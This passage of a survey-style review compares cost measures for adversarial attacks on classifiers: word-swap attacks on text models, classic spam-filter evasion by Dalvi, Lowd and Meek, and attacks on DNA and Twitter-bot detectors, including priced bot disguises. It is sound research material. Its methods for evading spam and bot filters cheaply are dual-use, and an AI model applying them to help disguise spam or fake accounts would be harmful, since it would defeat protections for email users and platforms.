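The TextTrojaners team later examined its own poor result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the judges found that 63% of the team's texts had changed in meaning and another 30% were nonsensical. In one text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Like BAE, the team's program takes its substitutes from a language model's guesses for a hidden word.

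### How errors add up

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether single replacements preserved the meaning of the surrounding text, and then estimated how often a whole attack would be acceptable. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the shares were lower for PWWS (13%), BERT-Attack (7%) and BAE (3%). BAE had the lowest share even though its limit on sentence similarity was the strictest of the four.

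If a share q of replacements is acceptable and each is independent of the others, an attack with i replacements has a probability of qⁱ of containing only acceptable ones. With q at 24%, that is 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues average this over the number of words each attack actually changed:

P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words. They estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid in this sense, and about 1% of BAE's.

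The independence assumption could make these estimates too low. If good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, more attacks than estimated will contain only good ones. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the estimates to be too high, because readers probably judge a sentence more harshly when it has several changes.

Their 4% and the 85.9% of TextFooler's texts that Dyrmishi's readers labelled correctly come from different tests, so the two figures need not conflict. A review can contain three bad replacements and still be clearly negative. That may be enough for someone posting fake reviews, but someone spreading a particular false claim also needs its details to stay the same.

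### A limit on each swap or a price for it

The same reasoning gives a cost function. Let qᵢ be the probability that replacement i is acceptable, again assuming independence. The probability that all of them are acceptable is the product of the qᵢ, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

cost = Σᵢ −ln qᵢ

A replacement with a 90% chance of being acceptable has a cost of 0.11, and one with a 50% chance has a cost of 0.69, about the same as six or seven of the safer replacements. The studies above found large differences between replacements. If every replacement had the same chance, the cost would be proportional to the modification count, and counting would lose no information.

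TFAdjusted's minimum word similarity, like Greedy Attack's distance filter, treats all permitted replacements alike. If ten replacements each have an independent 90% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. A budget for the sum of their negative log probabilities would prevent this build-up. A budget of 0.7 would allow six swaps at 90% or one at 50%.

Trading several small losses of meaning for one large one makes sense only if the two are equally bad. Leaving the rest of a warning untouched doesn't make up for deleting its "not". An attacker who has to preserve both the details and the general sense therefore needs to limit the meaning lost in each swap as well as the total.

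Sentence similarity falls as more words change, so a minimum similarity could serve as a rough limit on the number of changes. But Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives nearly the same similarity whether words are swapped for synonyms or antonyms. Average similarity was still about 0.8 after ten words were swapped for random common ones. TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, but Chiang and Lee saw similar behaviour in other encoders they tested.

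### Language models as judges

A language model can judge meaning much faster than people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to decide whether altered inputs to chat models keep their meaning, and compares its decisions with those of two people on 150 examples using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people.

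The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other. This agreement is encouraging, but it is averaged over several kinds of attack, and a judge could reach that level while still missing changed dates or negations.

A judge can also look reliable because the texts barely changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, has the model Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of texts three times each, and separately measures the edit distance between the texts in each pair. The edit distance serves here as a check on the judge rather than a measure of meaning, since a high rate of "same meaning" is informative only if the wording really changed.

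### The case for counting

Counting modified words is easy and gives the same result every time, at least when researchers split the text into words in the same way. Human raters are less consistent. Morris and colleagues had ten workers rate each text, and on average only about five of them chose the most common answer.

Human ratings also cost money. Przybyła and colleagues scored 53,544 altered texts automatically but had people judge only 600. At the six cents per answer that Morris and colleagues paid, ten answers on each of the 53,544 would cost about $32,000, and that covers only finished texts. TextFooler can try hundreds of versions of a single review, and nobody could ask readers about each one during the search.

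*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) defends automatic measures because people would otherwise have to relabel every adversarial example. Its method assumes that a very similar text keeps its original label. But it concedes that finding an acceptable amount of change for each task would take a study with human judges. Choosing a limit of 10% or 20% therefore still requires asking readers, and a limit that suits film reviews may not suit factual claims.

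The number of changed words can also be compared between papers only if the attacks follow the same rules for replacements. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but its rules were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on short film reviews under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. The genetic search also changed slightly fewer words, 17.2% compared with 18.9%, but needed about 40 times as many queries.

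## Spam filters of 2004 and 2005: attackers with a price for each change

Long before TextFooler, spam researchers gave each change its own price. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004 and just after, and corrects the common belief that it began in 2014. Those early filters were linear. Each word adds or subtracts a fixed number of points from an email's spam score, and the filter blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. The effect of one change therefore doesn't depend on the others, so there can't be pairs like "loan" and "mortgage" that only work together. When an attack on such a filter is hard to plan, it is usually because of the prices assigned to the changes.

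### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter is naive Bayes, which scores each feature of an email by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

LO(xᵢ) = log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

LO stands for "log odds". The filter adds these scores to a constant that reflects how common spam is, and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked email does. If wrongly blocking an email is worth −10, missing spam is worth −1 and a correct decision is worth 1, the filter should block an email only when the odds that it is spam are above 5.5 to 1.

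Let gap(x) be the amount by which a spam email x exceeds the threshold. Changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ lowers the total by ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ) = LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ), at a price of Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ). Let δ(i, x′ᵢ) equal 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) δ(i, x′ᵢ)

subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ) δ(i, x′ᵢ) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature

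This is an integer program, because the spammer either makes each change or doesn't. It closely resembles the knapsack problem, in which a packer with a weight limit looks for the most valuable set of items. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that provides a certain number of points. Dalvi and colleagues use this link to show that the spammer's problem is NP-hard.

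If every change costs 1, the spammer can easily solve the problem by making the most effective changes first until the email gets past the filter. In an invented example with unequal costs, a spammer adds harmless words to an email and each character costs 0.1, so longer words cost more.

| Word added | Price | Points off the spam score |
|---|---|---|
| linguistics | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| syntax | 0.6 | 3.0 |
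| verb | 0.4 | 2.1 |

With a gap of 5, "linguistics" is the best choice by count, since it is enough by itself, but "syntax" and "verb" together have a lower price, 1.0 instead of 1.1. Now suppose the gap is 5.15. A greedy search that always takes the most points per unit of price adds "verb" and then "syntax", which total only 5.1 points. It then has to add "linguistics" too, which brings the total price to 2.1, although "linguistics" alone would have been enough at 1.1.

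Dalvi and colleagues avoid such mistakes with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems. They round the points to whole steps. If M(i, w) is the lowest price for taking w steps off the score using only the first i features, then

M(i, w) = min over x′ᵢ of [M(i − 1, w − ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ)) + Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)]

The attacker can also leave feature i unchanged, at a price of zero. The program stores each result to avoid computing it again. Smaller steps make the answer more accurate but take longer to compute.

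The spammer disguises an email only if the cheapest disguise costs less than ΔU, the spammer's gain from getting the email through. Otherwise, the spammer leaves the email as it is. The attacker's budget therefore depends on what the email is worth, whereas a cap of 20% of the words is the same whatever the email's value.

The rule also gives a quick way to exclude some attacks. Suppose the gap is 10 points and the gain is 20. The spammer then needs changes that remove at least half a point per unit of price. If the best available change removes only 0.4, spending the whole 20 would remove just 8 points, so no disguise within that budget can close the gap. A later attack on card-fraud detectors uses a similar ratio, effect divided by cost, to guide a greedy search.

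### Three price lists for the same spam

The experiments set the spammer's gain at 20 and tested three kinds of attack. In the first, the spammer added words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character, as if the spammer paid for the amount of data sent. In the third, the spammer replaced words with WordNet synonyms at a cost of 1 each. The gain therefore covered about 20 words or 200 characters.

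One of the two test collections, Ling-Spam, has 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the spam emails got through when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10. The last column gives the results for a second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed to anticipate the spammer.

| Spammer's changes | Price | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by anticipating filter |
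|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 | – |
| Added words | 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words | 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

Two of these price lists are just counts. Only the price per character varies from one word to another, and it made almost no difference to how much spam got through. The spammer's gain was so large that he could afford to disguise nearly every email under either price list, so the experiment can't show how much prices matter when the gain is smaller relative to them. The type of pricing did affect computing time. Finding the best words to add took less than 5 milliseconds per email at a flat price per word, where greedy search is enough, and about 500 milliseconds at a price per character.

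When an email arrives, the anticipating filter calculates which spam emails the spammer would have altered to produce it, and adds their probabilities to the probability that it is spam. In both word-adding scenarios, the filter also reduced the number of legitimate emails blocked from two to none. Spammers in this model rarely send spam unaltered, so an email that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be genuine.

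To do this, the filter needs the spammer's prices and gain. In the experiments it was given the exact figures, and the spammer knew everything about the original filter but not that it had changed. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), call these assumptions unrealistic. The results are therefore closer to a best case for the defender than to a forecast.

### The price of removing the product's name

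In a second paper from 2005, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek study a spammer who doesn't know how the filter works. The spammer has one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive. Let xᵃ be the email the spammer would most like to send, and let a(x) be the cost of sending x instead. The minimal adversarial cost is

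MAC = min a(x), over all emails x that the filter accepts

How hard a filter is to evade depends on the attacker as well as the filter. A spammer who doesn't care what the email contains can use any email the filter accepts, including the one they already have, so they don't need to query the filter. A spammer with a particular product to sell has to find an accepted email that still advertises it.

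Lowd and Meek mostly use a linear cost function:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. If the features record only whether each word is present, |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ| is 1 for a word the spammer has added or removed and 0 for any other. In the uniform version, every aᵢ is 1, so the total is the modification count.

Lowd and Meek explain why prices might differ by taking xᵃ to be the email with the best sales pitch. Any change weakens the pitch, but they expect removing the product's name to cost the spammer more than removing most other words. Deleting the name takes no more work than deleting "the", but the spammer loses sales because readers can't easily buy a product that the email doesn't name.

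Suppose an email scores 5 points over the spam filter's threshold. Removing the product's name lowers the score by 6 points, and removing "cheap" or "offer" lowers it by 3 points each. The spammer can get the email through by removing either the name or both of the other words. Removing the name is better by count because it takes only one change. But if the name has a price of 10 and the other words have a price of 1 each, removing the name costs 10 and removing the other two words costs 2.

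Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the example of a payload URL, the link that a spam email is sent to deliver. Unlike a count of changes, their cost function also allows a price of zero for features that the attacker doesn't care about and an infinite price for features that must stay as they are.

Rewriting a message is now very cheap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested how well language models write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one person. Generating a whole email cost between $0.002 and $0.004. But a spammer still loses as much as before if the rewrite drops the link or the product's name.

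### Where to spend on a linear filter

Some features can take any value, such as the length of a message or the share of it in capital letters. If every feature is like this and can change by any amount, the cheapest attack on a linear filter changes only one of them. Let wᵢ be the filter's weight for feature i, the number of points that one unit of the feature adds. To remove g points by changing feature i alone, the attacker has to move it by g/|wᵢ| units, which costs

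aᵢ g / |wᵢ|

The attacker spends the least by changing only the feature with the highest weight-to-cost ratio, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because the same money spent on any other feature removes no more points.

For example, suppose feature A has a weight of 4 and a price of 8 per unit, while feature B has a weight of 1 and a price of 1 per unit. To lower the score by 6, the attacker can change A by 1.5 units at a price of 12, or B by 6 units at a price of 6. B is the better choice, although A has four times the weight. Both attacks change one feature, so they are equal if we count only the number of features changed.

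The attacker can find the best feature without seeing the weights. Lowd and Meek's method changes the blocked email toward the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's classification flips. It then adjusts the last feature changed to get very close to the threshold. From there, it measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the classification again, which reveals their relative weights. With more queries, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they want. Nelson and colleagues extend this kind of result, including the separate price for each change, to many filters with curved boundaries, using a method that doesn't need to work out the filter's weights.

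Yes-or-no features are harder to attack because a word is either in the email or not. The spammer can change each word only once, and changing the one with the best ratio may not lower the score enough to get past the filter. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, again by reduction from subset-sum. But they also prove that when every change has the same price, a spammer can always find an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a reasonable number of queries.

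Their procedure begins with the accepted email and lists every word in which it differs from the spam. It then shortens the list in two ways, as long as the filter still accepts the result:

- It undoes any single change that isn't needed.
- It replaces any two changes with one new change.

To see why the final list is short enough, suppose the best attack uses m changes to remove the necessary g points. At least one of them must remove g/m points or more. Now suppose the procedure has stopped with more than 2m changes. None of them is unnecessary, so leaving out any one brings the total below g. The rest still number at least 2m and can form m pairs, so some pair must remove less than g/m points. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the best attack would have worked, and the procedure wouldn't have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both attacks.)

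The argument needs every change to have the same price, because otherwise replacing two changes with one can raise the total cost. In the example with the product's name, the procedure might start with all three words removed, put back "cheap" and then "offer", and stop with only the name missing. That is the fewest changes possible, but it costs 10 when the spammer could have paid 2. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the guarantee as covering weighted prices, but Lowd and Meek prove it only for uniform ones.

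Lowd and Meek note that uniform costs can express less than linear costs in general, but make some problems tractable.

### Half a million Hotmail messages

To test the procedure, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, differ in how they set their weights. They used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, and each wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail in the test set. The spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words or 1,000 random ones.

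| Words available | Filter | Median changes | Median ratio to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

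The number of changes was never more than 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of two. The figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attack couldn't start because it never found a word that changed the filter's classification.

Every added or disguised word had a cost of 1 in this experiment, so removing the product's name had the same cost as removing any other word. The low ratios show that the spammer can come close to the smallest number of changes, but not whether the resulting emails would still sell anything.

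The number of changes leaves out the queries an attacker sends. Against naive Bayes, using the whole dictionary instead of the common words saved 11 changes but took 236,000 more queries, or about 21,000 for each change saved. Lowd and Meek examine this tradeoff directly in their paper on good words. Their spammer only adds words typical of legitimate mail, and the table shows how many words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through.

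| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public word lists | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test words needed fewer of them to get past it than to get past naive Bayes. Its largest weights were further from zero, so a few well-chosen words had a big effect. Adding random words backfired against both filters because spammers were already doing this, and the filters had learned to associate many of those words with spam.

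Which method costs the spammer least depends on how many emails they plan to send. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but suggest that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The spammer makes the queries once but adds the extra words to every email. Against naive Bayes, searching for the best words instead of using the first good ones found saves 30 words per email but takes about 59,000 more queries. If a query costs as much as adding one word to one email, the longer search lowers the total cost after about 2,000 emails. If a query costs 100 times as much, that takes about 200,000 emails.

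### One swap, two changes

A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" makes one substitution, but a filter that records which words are present registers two changes, because "money" has disappeared and "cash" has appeared. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), use the term cross-substitution for replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose. They argue that Lowd and Meek's cost function overstates the cost of these substitutions and so makes filters look safer than they are.

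The count for this one swap depends entirely on how the filter or the researcher represents the email.

| Representation | Changes when "cash" replaces "money" |
|---|---|
| Words in order | 1 |
| List of words present, including both | 2 |
| List of words present, including only "money" | 1 |
| List of synonym groups present | 0 |
| Characters in order | 5 |

The second row assumes that "money" appears once and "cash" not at all. If "money" appears twice and the spammer replaces only one occurrence, "money" is still present and the count falls to 1. In their synonym scenario, Dalvi and colleagues avoided counting one substitution as two changes by treating each position in the email as a feature, as most later attacks on text do.

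Li and Vorobeychik instead give each word i a group Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes, including the word itself, and change the cost function to

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min over j of aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the spammer's preferred email and j runs over the words in Fᵢ that the spammer has added or removed. A word whose group hasn't changed adds nothing. After the swap, the term for "money" is zero, because "cash" is now present just as "money" was before. The term for "cash" is zero too, because "money" is now absent just as "cash" was. The swap therefore costs nothing, while deleting "money" without a substitute still costs the full price.

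In simulated attacks on filters for the Enron email collection, the new function gave much lower costs than the old one, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. But counting swaps as free can set the cost too low, because a swap can change the meaning. The groups in those simulations contained words that differ by a letter or two, and changing two letters can turn "cash" into "cost". Synonyms can also change the meaning, since most of the WordNet replacements that Chiang and Lee checked had the wrong sense for the sentence.

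Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, tested both cost functions on people. They paid 265 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to edit spam so that it passed a filter but stayed close to the original. Each worker had 20 attempts per task and earned more for a closer match. The scoring penalized every word added or removed in some tasks and exempted substitutions in others. The workers didn't know which rule applied.

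Average scores were 30.1 with free substitutions and 24.0 without. The same edits score higher when some of them are free, so the difference doesn't prove that the workers found the filter easier to beat. When the filter gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, the two averages were almost equal, at 20.6 and 20.0.

Synonyms made up less than 3% of the workers' edits, while swaps of one or two characters, many of them deliberate misspellings, made up more than 45%. This filter's list had only 500 words, so misspelling a listed word would usually remove it from the email without adding another listed word, and count as one change. The workers also found it harder to get an email through when more of its words were on the list.

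## The same search applied to DNA sequences, bot accounts and web traffic

Greedy search needs an input made of separate parts, a set of candidate replacements for each part and a classifier to query, so it isn't limited to text. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) applied the search from Kuleshov's 2018 text attack to DNA and proteins. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers of Twitter accounts and internet traffic. They compared greedy search with methods that always find the lowest-cost attack, and in one experiment they priced the changes in dollars.

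### What counts as a synonym in DNA

Kuleshov and colleagues call x′ an adversarial synonym of x if the classifier gives x′ the wrong label and

d(x, x′) ≤ γ

where d is a distance that researchers define for each kind of data and γ is the limit on it. For text, they limit the change in meaning and fluency, much as in 2018. For DNA, they use the genetic code.

DNA is a string of chemical units called nucleotides, written as the letters A, C, G and T. In the parts that code for proteins, each group of three letters, or codon, specifies one amino acid in the protein. Most amino acids have several synonymous codons. TTT and TTC, for example, both specify phenylalanine, so replacing one with the other leaves the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues set γ = 0 and define the distance between two sequences as zero if they differ only by such swaps and infinity otherwise. The attack can therefore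 replace a codon with any synonymous one but make no other changes.

The classifiers had to recognise exons, the stretches of a gene that remain after the cell cuts out the rest. The real examples were mouse exons of up to 400 letters, and the false ones were made by randomly changing half the letters in mouse exons. The dataset had 100,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences. The program ran a full greedy search over the allowed swaps and stopped when it reached a target score of 0.9 or had changed half the letters.

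| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.6% | 8.9% | 9–10% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% | 8.0% | 9–10% |
| Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 8.7% | about 5% |

Kuleshov and colleagues say typical attacks change 10–30% of the symbols, so these DNA attacks needed relatively few changes. A faster search that ranks positions first, as TextFooler does, left the LSTM with 12.3% accuracy. Training the LSTM on slightly altered inputs raised its accuracy under the full attack from 8.9% to 33.9%.

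### Counting letters, codons or amino acids

The share of symbols changed depends on what counts as a symbol. In an exon of 399 letters, or 133 codons, changing 10% of the letters could give these counts:

| Unit | Number changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 40 | 10% |
| Codons | up to 40 | up to 30% |
| Amino acids | 0 | 0% |

The number of codons changed is lower than the number of letters changed if some swaps change more than one letter. TCT and AGC both specify serine, for example, but differ in all three positions. Changes can also be counted in four-letter strings, because the naive Bayes classifier's features are the counts of every such string in the exon. Changing one letter in the middle of an exon alters four overlapping strings.

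None of these counts measures the attacker's cost. Changing a letter in a file costs nothing, and Kuleshov and colleagues don't describe anyone who would pay for each change. The rule about codons preserves the protein no matter how many letters the attack changes.

Synonymous swaps preserve the protein, but some change how fast a cell makes it or how long the RNA copy of the gene lasts (Oelschlaeger, 2024, *Molecular Mechanisms and the Significance of Synonymous Mutations*). Pavinato and Hey (2026), in *Estimating the evolutionary fitness of specific synonymous codon changes*, estimated the effect of natural selection on all 134 synonymous swaps that change a single letter in fruit flies. About half fell in the range that biologists often treat as effectively neutral. The others were weakly helpful or harmful, and reversing a swap reversed its effect. A biological cost function would therefore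 assign different values to different swaps, and to a swap and its reverse.

Treating all the swaps as harmless is still a good approximation for some purposes. In *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects*, Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues (2026) edited essential genes in human cells and estimated that 0.28% of their synonymous edits affected growth, compared with 10.4% of edits that changed an amino acid. But they measured growth over a few weeks in the laboratory, so they could have missed the weak effects that natural selection acts on over many generations.

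Kuleshov and colleagues attribute adversarial synonyms to chance. With a large vocabulary and limited training data, some words will happen to be more common under one label, and the classifier will learn to rely on them. This seems a weak explanation for DNA, which has only 64 codons. Under their model, even with just 100,000 codons of training data, chance would make a typical codon only about 5% more or less common under one label, and 100,000 exons contain far more codons than that. A more likely reason is that some synonymous codons are more common than others in real genes, and randomly changing half the letters weakens this pattern. Swapping common codons for rare ones would then make a real exon resemble a scrambled one.

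The same paper also reports attacks on classifiers of proteins represented as graphs. Here a synonym is the same graph with its points listed in a different order. On one collection, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 30.1%. The attacks moved 15% of the rows on average across three collections, although reordering leaves the graph unchanged. Many graph classifiers ignore the order of the points by design, so this result may not apply to them.

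Newer DNA models are also vulnerable. In *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), TextFooler reduced the accuracy of five of them by an average of 94.7% in relative terms, and BERT-Attack by 99.0%. But a more successful attack may also be more likely to change a sequence's biological meaning. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models* (Yoo, Shin and colleagues, 2024) found that changing single letters reduced accuracy the most but was also the most likely to change what the sequence means. Changing whole codons preserved the meaning better.

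### Attacks as paths through a graph

Kulynych and colleagues represent each input the attacker could produce as a node in a graph. An edge connects two nodes if a single allowed change turns the first input into the second, and its weight is the cost of that change. An attack is a path from the original input to one that the classifier mislabels, and its cost is the sum of the weights along the path.

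In the graph, the price of a change can depend on the changes made before it, which isn't possible when each feature has its own separate price. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives an example from fake votes on a website that ranks chatbots, where the attacker may need a new account after every m votes to avoid detection. If m is 100, with accounts at $5 each and votes at $0.025, the 100th vote costs $0.025 and the 101st costs $5.025. The graph's edge for the 101st vote would include the price of the new account.

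In an invented example, an attacker wants a detector to label a bot account as human and can make only these purchases:

| Starting point | Purchase | Price | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original account | Replies | $6 | Human |
| Original account | Likes | $1 | Bot |
| Account with likes | More likes | $2 | Human |
| Original account | Retweets | $2 | Bot |
| Account with retweets | More retweets | $5 | Human |

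Buying replies takes one edge and costs $6, while buying likes twice takes two edges and costs $3 in total. The path with the fewest changes therefore costs twice as much as the cheapest path.

Uniform-cost search always continues from the node that costs the least to reach. Here it examines the account with likes ($1), then the one with retweets ($2), then the one with more likes ($3). The detector labels that last account human, so the search stops. It had already found the option of buying replies, but it accepts a node only when no cheaper one remains to be examined. This guarantees the cheapest result, as long as no edge has a negative price.

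A* search adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. Suppose the estimates are $2 after the first likes and $3 after the first retweets. The totals are then $3 for likes, $5 for retweets and $6 for replies, which require no further spending. A* continues from likes and reaches the $3 solution without examining the account with retweets.

A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution if its estimates never exceed the true remaining cost. Kulynych and colleagues call such estimates an admissible heuristic. An overestimate of $6 after the first likes would bring their total to $7. A* would then examine retweets, find that adding more brought the cost to $7, and accept the replies at $6. An estimate of zero everywhere always meets the requirement, but it turns A* into uniform-cost search.

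Hill climbing is a form of greedy search because it keeps only the best-scoring option at each step. The result depends on how the options are scored. If the score is cost plus the original estimates, the attacker buys likes twice and pays $3 in total. If the score is the detector's confidence, as in most text attacks, the attacker would probably buy the replies, because that one purchase flips the label.

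### A safe estimate for a linear classifier

The difficulty with A* is finding estimates that are high enough to save work but never too high. Kulynych and colleagues solve this for linear classifiers by ignoring the rules about which inputs are possible. Removing those rules can only make the attack cheaper, so the cheapest attack without them is a safe estimate. If the cost is the total amount by which the classifier's inputs change, the estimate is

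h(x) = |f(x)| / max |wᵢ|

where |f(x)| is the distance of the score from the threshold and the wᵢ are the classifier's weights. In effect, the formula assumes that the attacker can spend everything on the feature with the largest weight.

Suppose the score has to fall by 6 and the largest weight is 2, so the estimated cost is 3. If each allowed change alters two inputs by one unit each, it costs 2 and lowers the score by at most 4. The attacker needs at least two changes, at a cost of 4, so the estimate is below the true cost, as it should be. If each feature had a different cost, the formula would divide by the largest ratio of weight to cost, the same ratio Lowd and Meek's spammer uses to choose which features to change.

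Calculating the estimate requires full knowledge of the classifier. If the classifier is non-linear, computing an estimate that is never too high also takes a lot of computation. Kulynych and colleagues tried a faster approximation on one non-linear classifier, and A* found the minimum every time. But the approximation can be too high, so it doesn't guarantee that A* will find the minimum.

They also overstate how slow uniform-cost search would be without an estimate. In their toy example, an attacker can change two features of an account by up to 30 steps each, and they calculate that searching the graph could take 36 years. Their figure counts every sequence of changes separately, even when two sequences produce the same account. There are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts, and a search that remembers which ones it has examined would finish almost immediately.

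### Disguising a Twitter bot

For the bot experiment, Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 Twitter accounts from 2016 that people had labelled as bots or humans. Each account had fewer than 1,000 followers. The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model, with 88% accuracy. It used 12 features, including the numbers of tweets, replies and retweets, the age of the account and the apps that posted its tweets. The researchers sorted the values of each feature, except the list of apps, into 20 ranges.

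The attacker could move a number into the next range up or down, or add or remove an app. Every change added 2 to the total distance, because it switched one of the classifier's yes-or-no inputs off and another on. Halving the total gives the number of changes, but it doesn't show how much money the attacker would spend. Kulynych and colleagues chose this measure partly because it made a safe estimate for A* easy to calculate.

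The attack targeted the 41 test accounts that the classifier labelled as bots. Flipping the label took an average of 2.2 changes, and reaching 75% confidence in "human" took 3.9. The table compares the minimum cost with the costs of the attacks that different searches found.

| Search | Flipping the label | Reaching 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost and A* | Minimum | Minimum |
| A* with estimates multiplied by up to 10 | Minimum | At most 1.2 times the minimum |
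| Hill climbing, using the A* score | Minimum | At most 1.2 times the minimum |
| A* with random estimates | Up to 11 times the minimum | – |

A* examined up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. Multiplying its estimates by a constant factor makes it faster still but weakens the guarantee of a minimum-cost result. With a factor of five, the result may have up to five times the minimum cost. In practice, multiplying the estimates cut the running time by three orders of magnitude and hardly raised the cost. Hill climbing did about as well, but without any guarantee.

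The conditions here favour greedy search because the attacks are short, every change counts equally against the attacker, and the classifier is linear, which rules out pairs of changes that work only together. The comparison doesn't show how hill climbing would do if some changes counted more than others.

Changes that count equally can also take very different amounts of effort. One published attack makes an account older, moving it from the range of 1,177–1,270 days to 1,270–1,384 days. The attacker might have to wait up to three months for this change, which counts the same as removing an app from the list. The rules also let the attacker make an account younger, which is impossible without starting a new one.

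An attacker who doesn't know the classifier may also prefer to make more changes than the minimum needed to flip the label. Kulynych and colleagues tested the altered accounts on four other classifiers. Accounts changed just enough to flip the original classifier's label fooled the others 38–74% of the time, while those changed further, until it gave the wrong label with 75% confidence, fooled them 84–100% of the time.

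### The bot attack in dollars

In a separate run, Kulynych and colleagues used prices from online services, which charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could change only four features (tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet) and could only increase them. The weight of each edge was the price of moving the account into the next range. They used uniform-cost search, which finds the lowest total price under these weights.

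| Goal | Accounts where an attack existed | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the label | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| Reach 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The most expensive disguise cost thousands of times as much as the cheapest. The averages leave out accounts that the attacker couldn't disguise. This exclusion also explains why the highest cost is lower for the harder goal. Only about eight accounts could reach 75% confidence, so the average cost of reaching it is very uncertain.

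The search found an attack for every account in the main bot experiment but failed on 30% of them in this one. Prices alone can't explain the difference, because the attacker also lost access to eight features and could no longer reduce any of the others. A better test would allow the same changes and vary only the prices.

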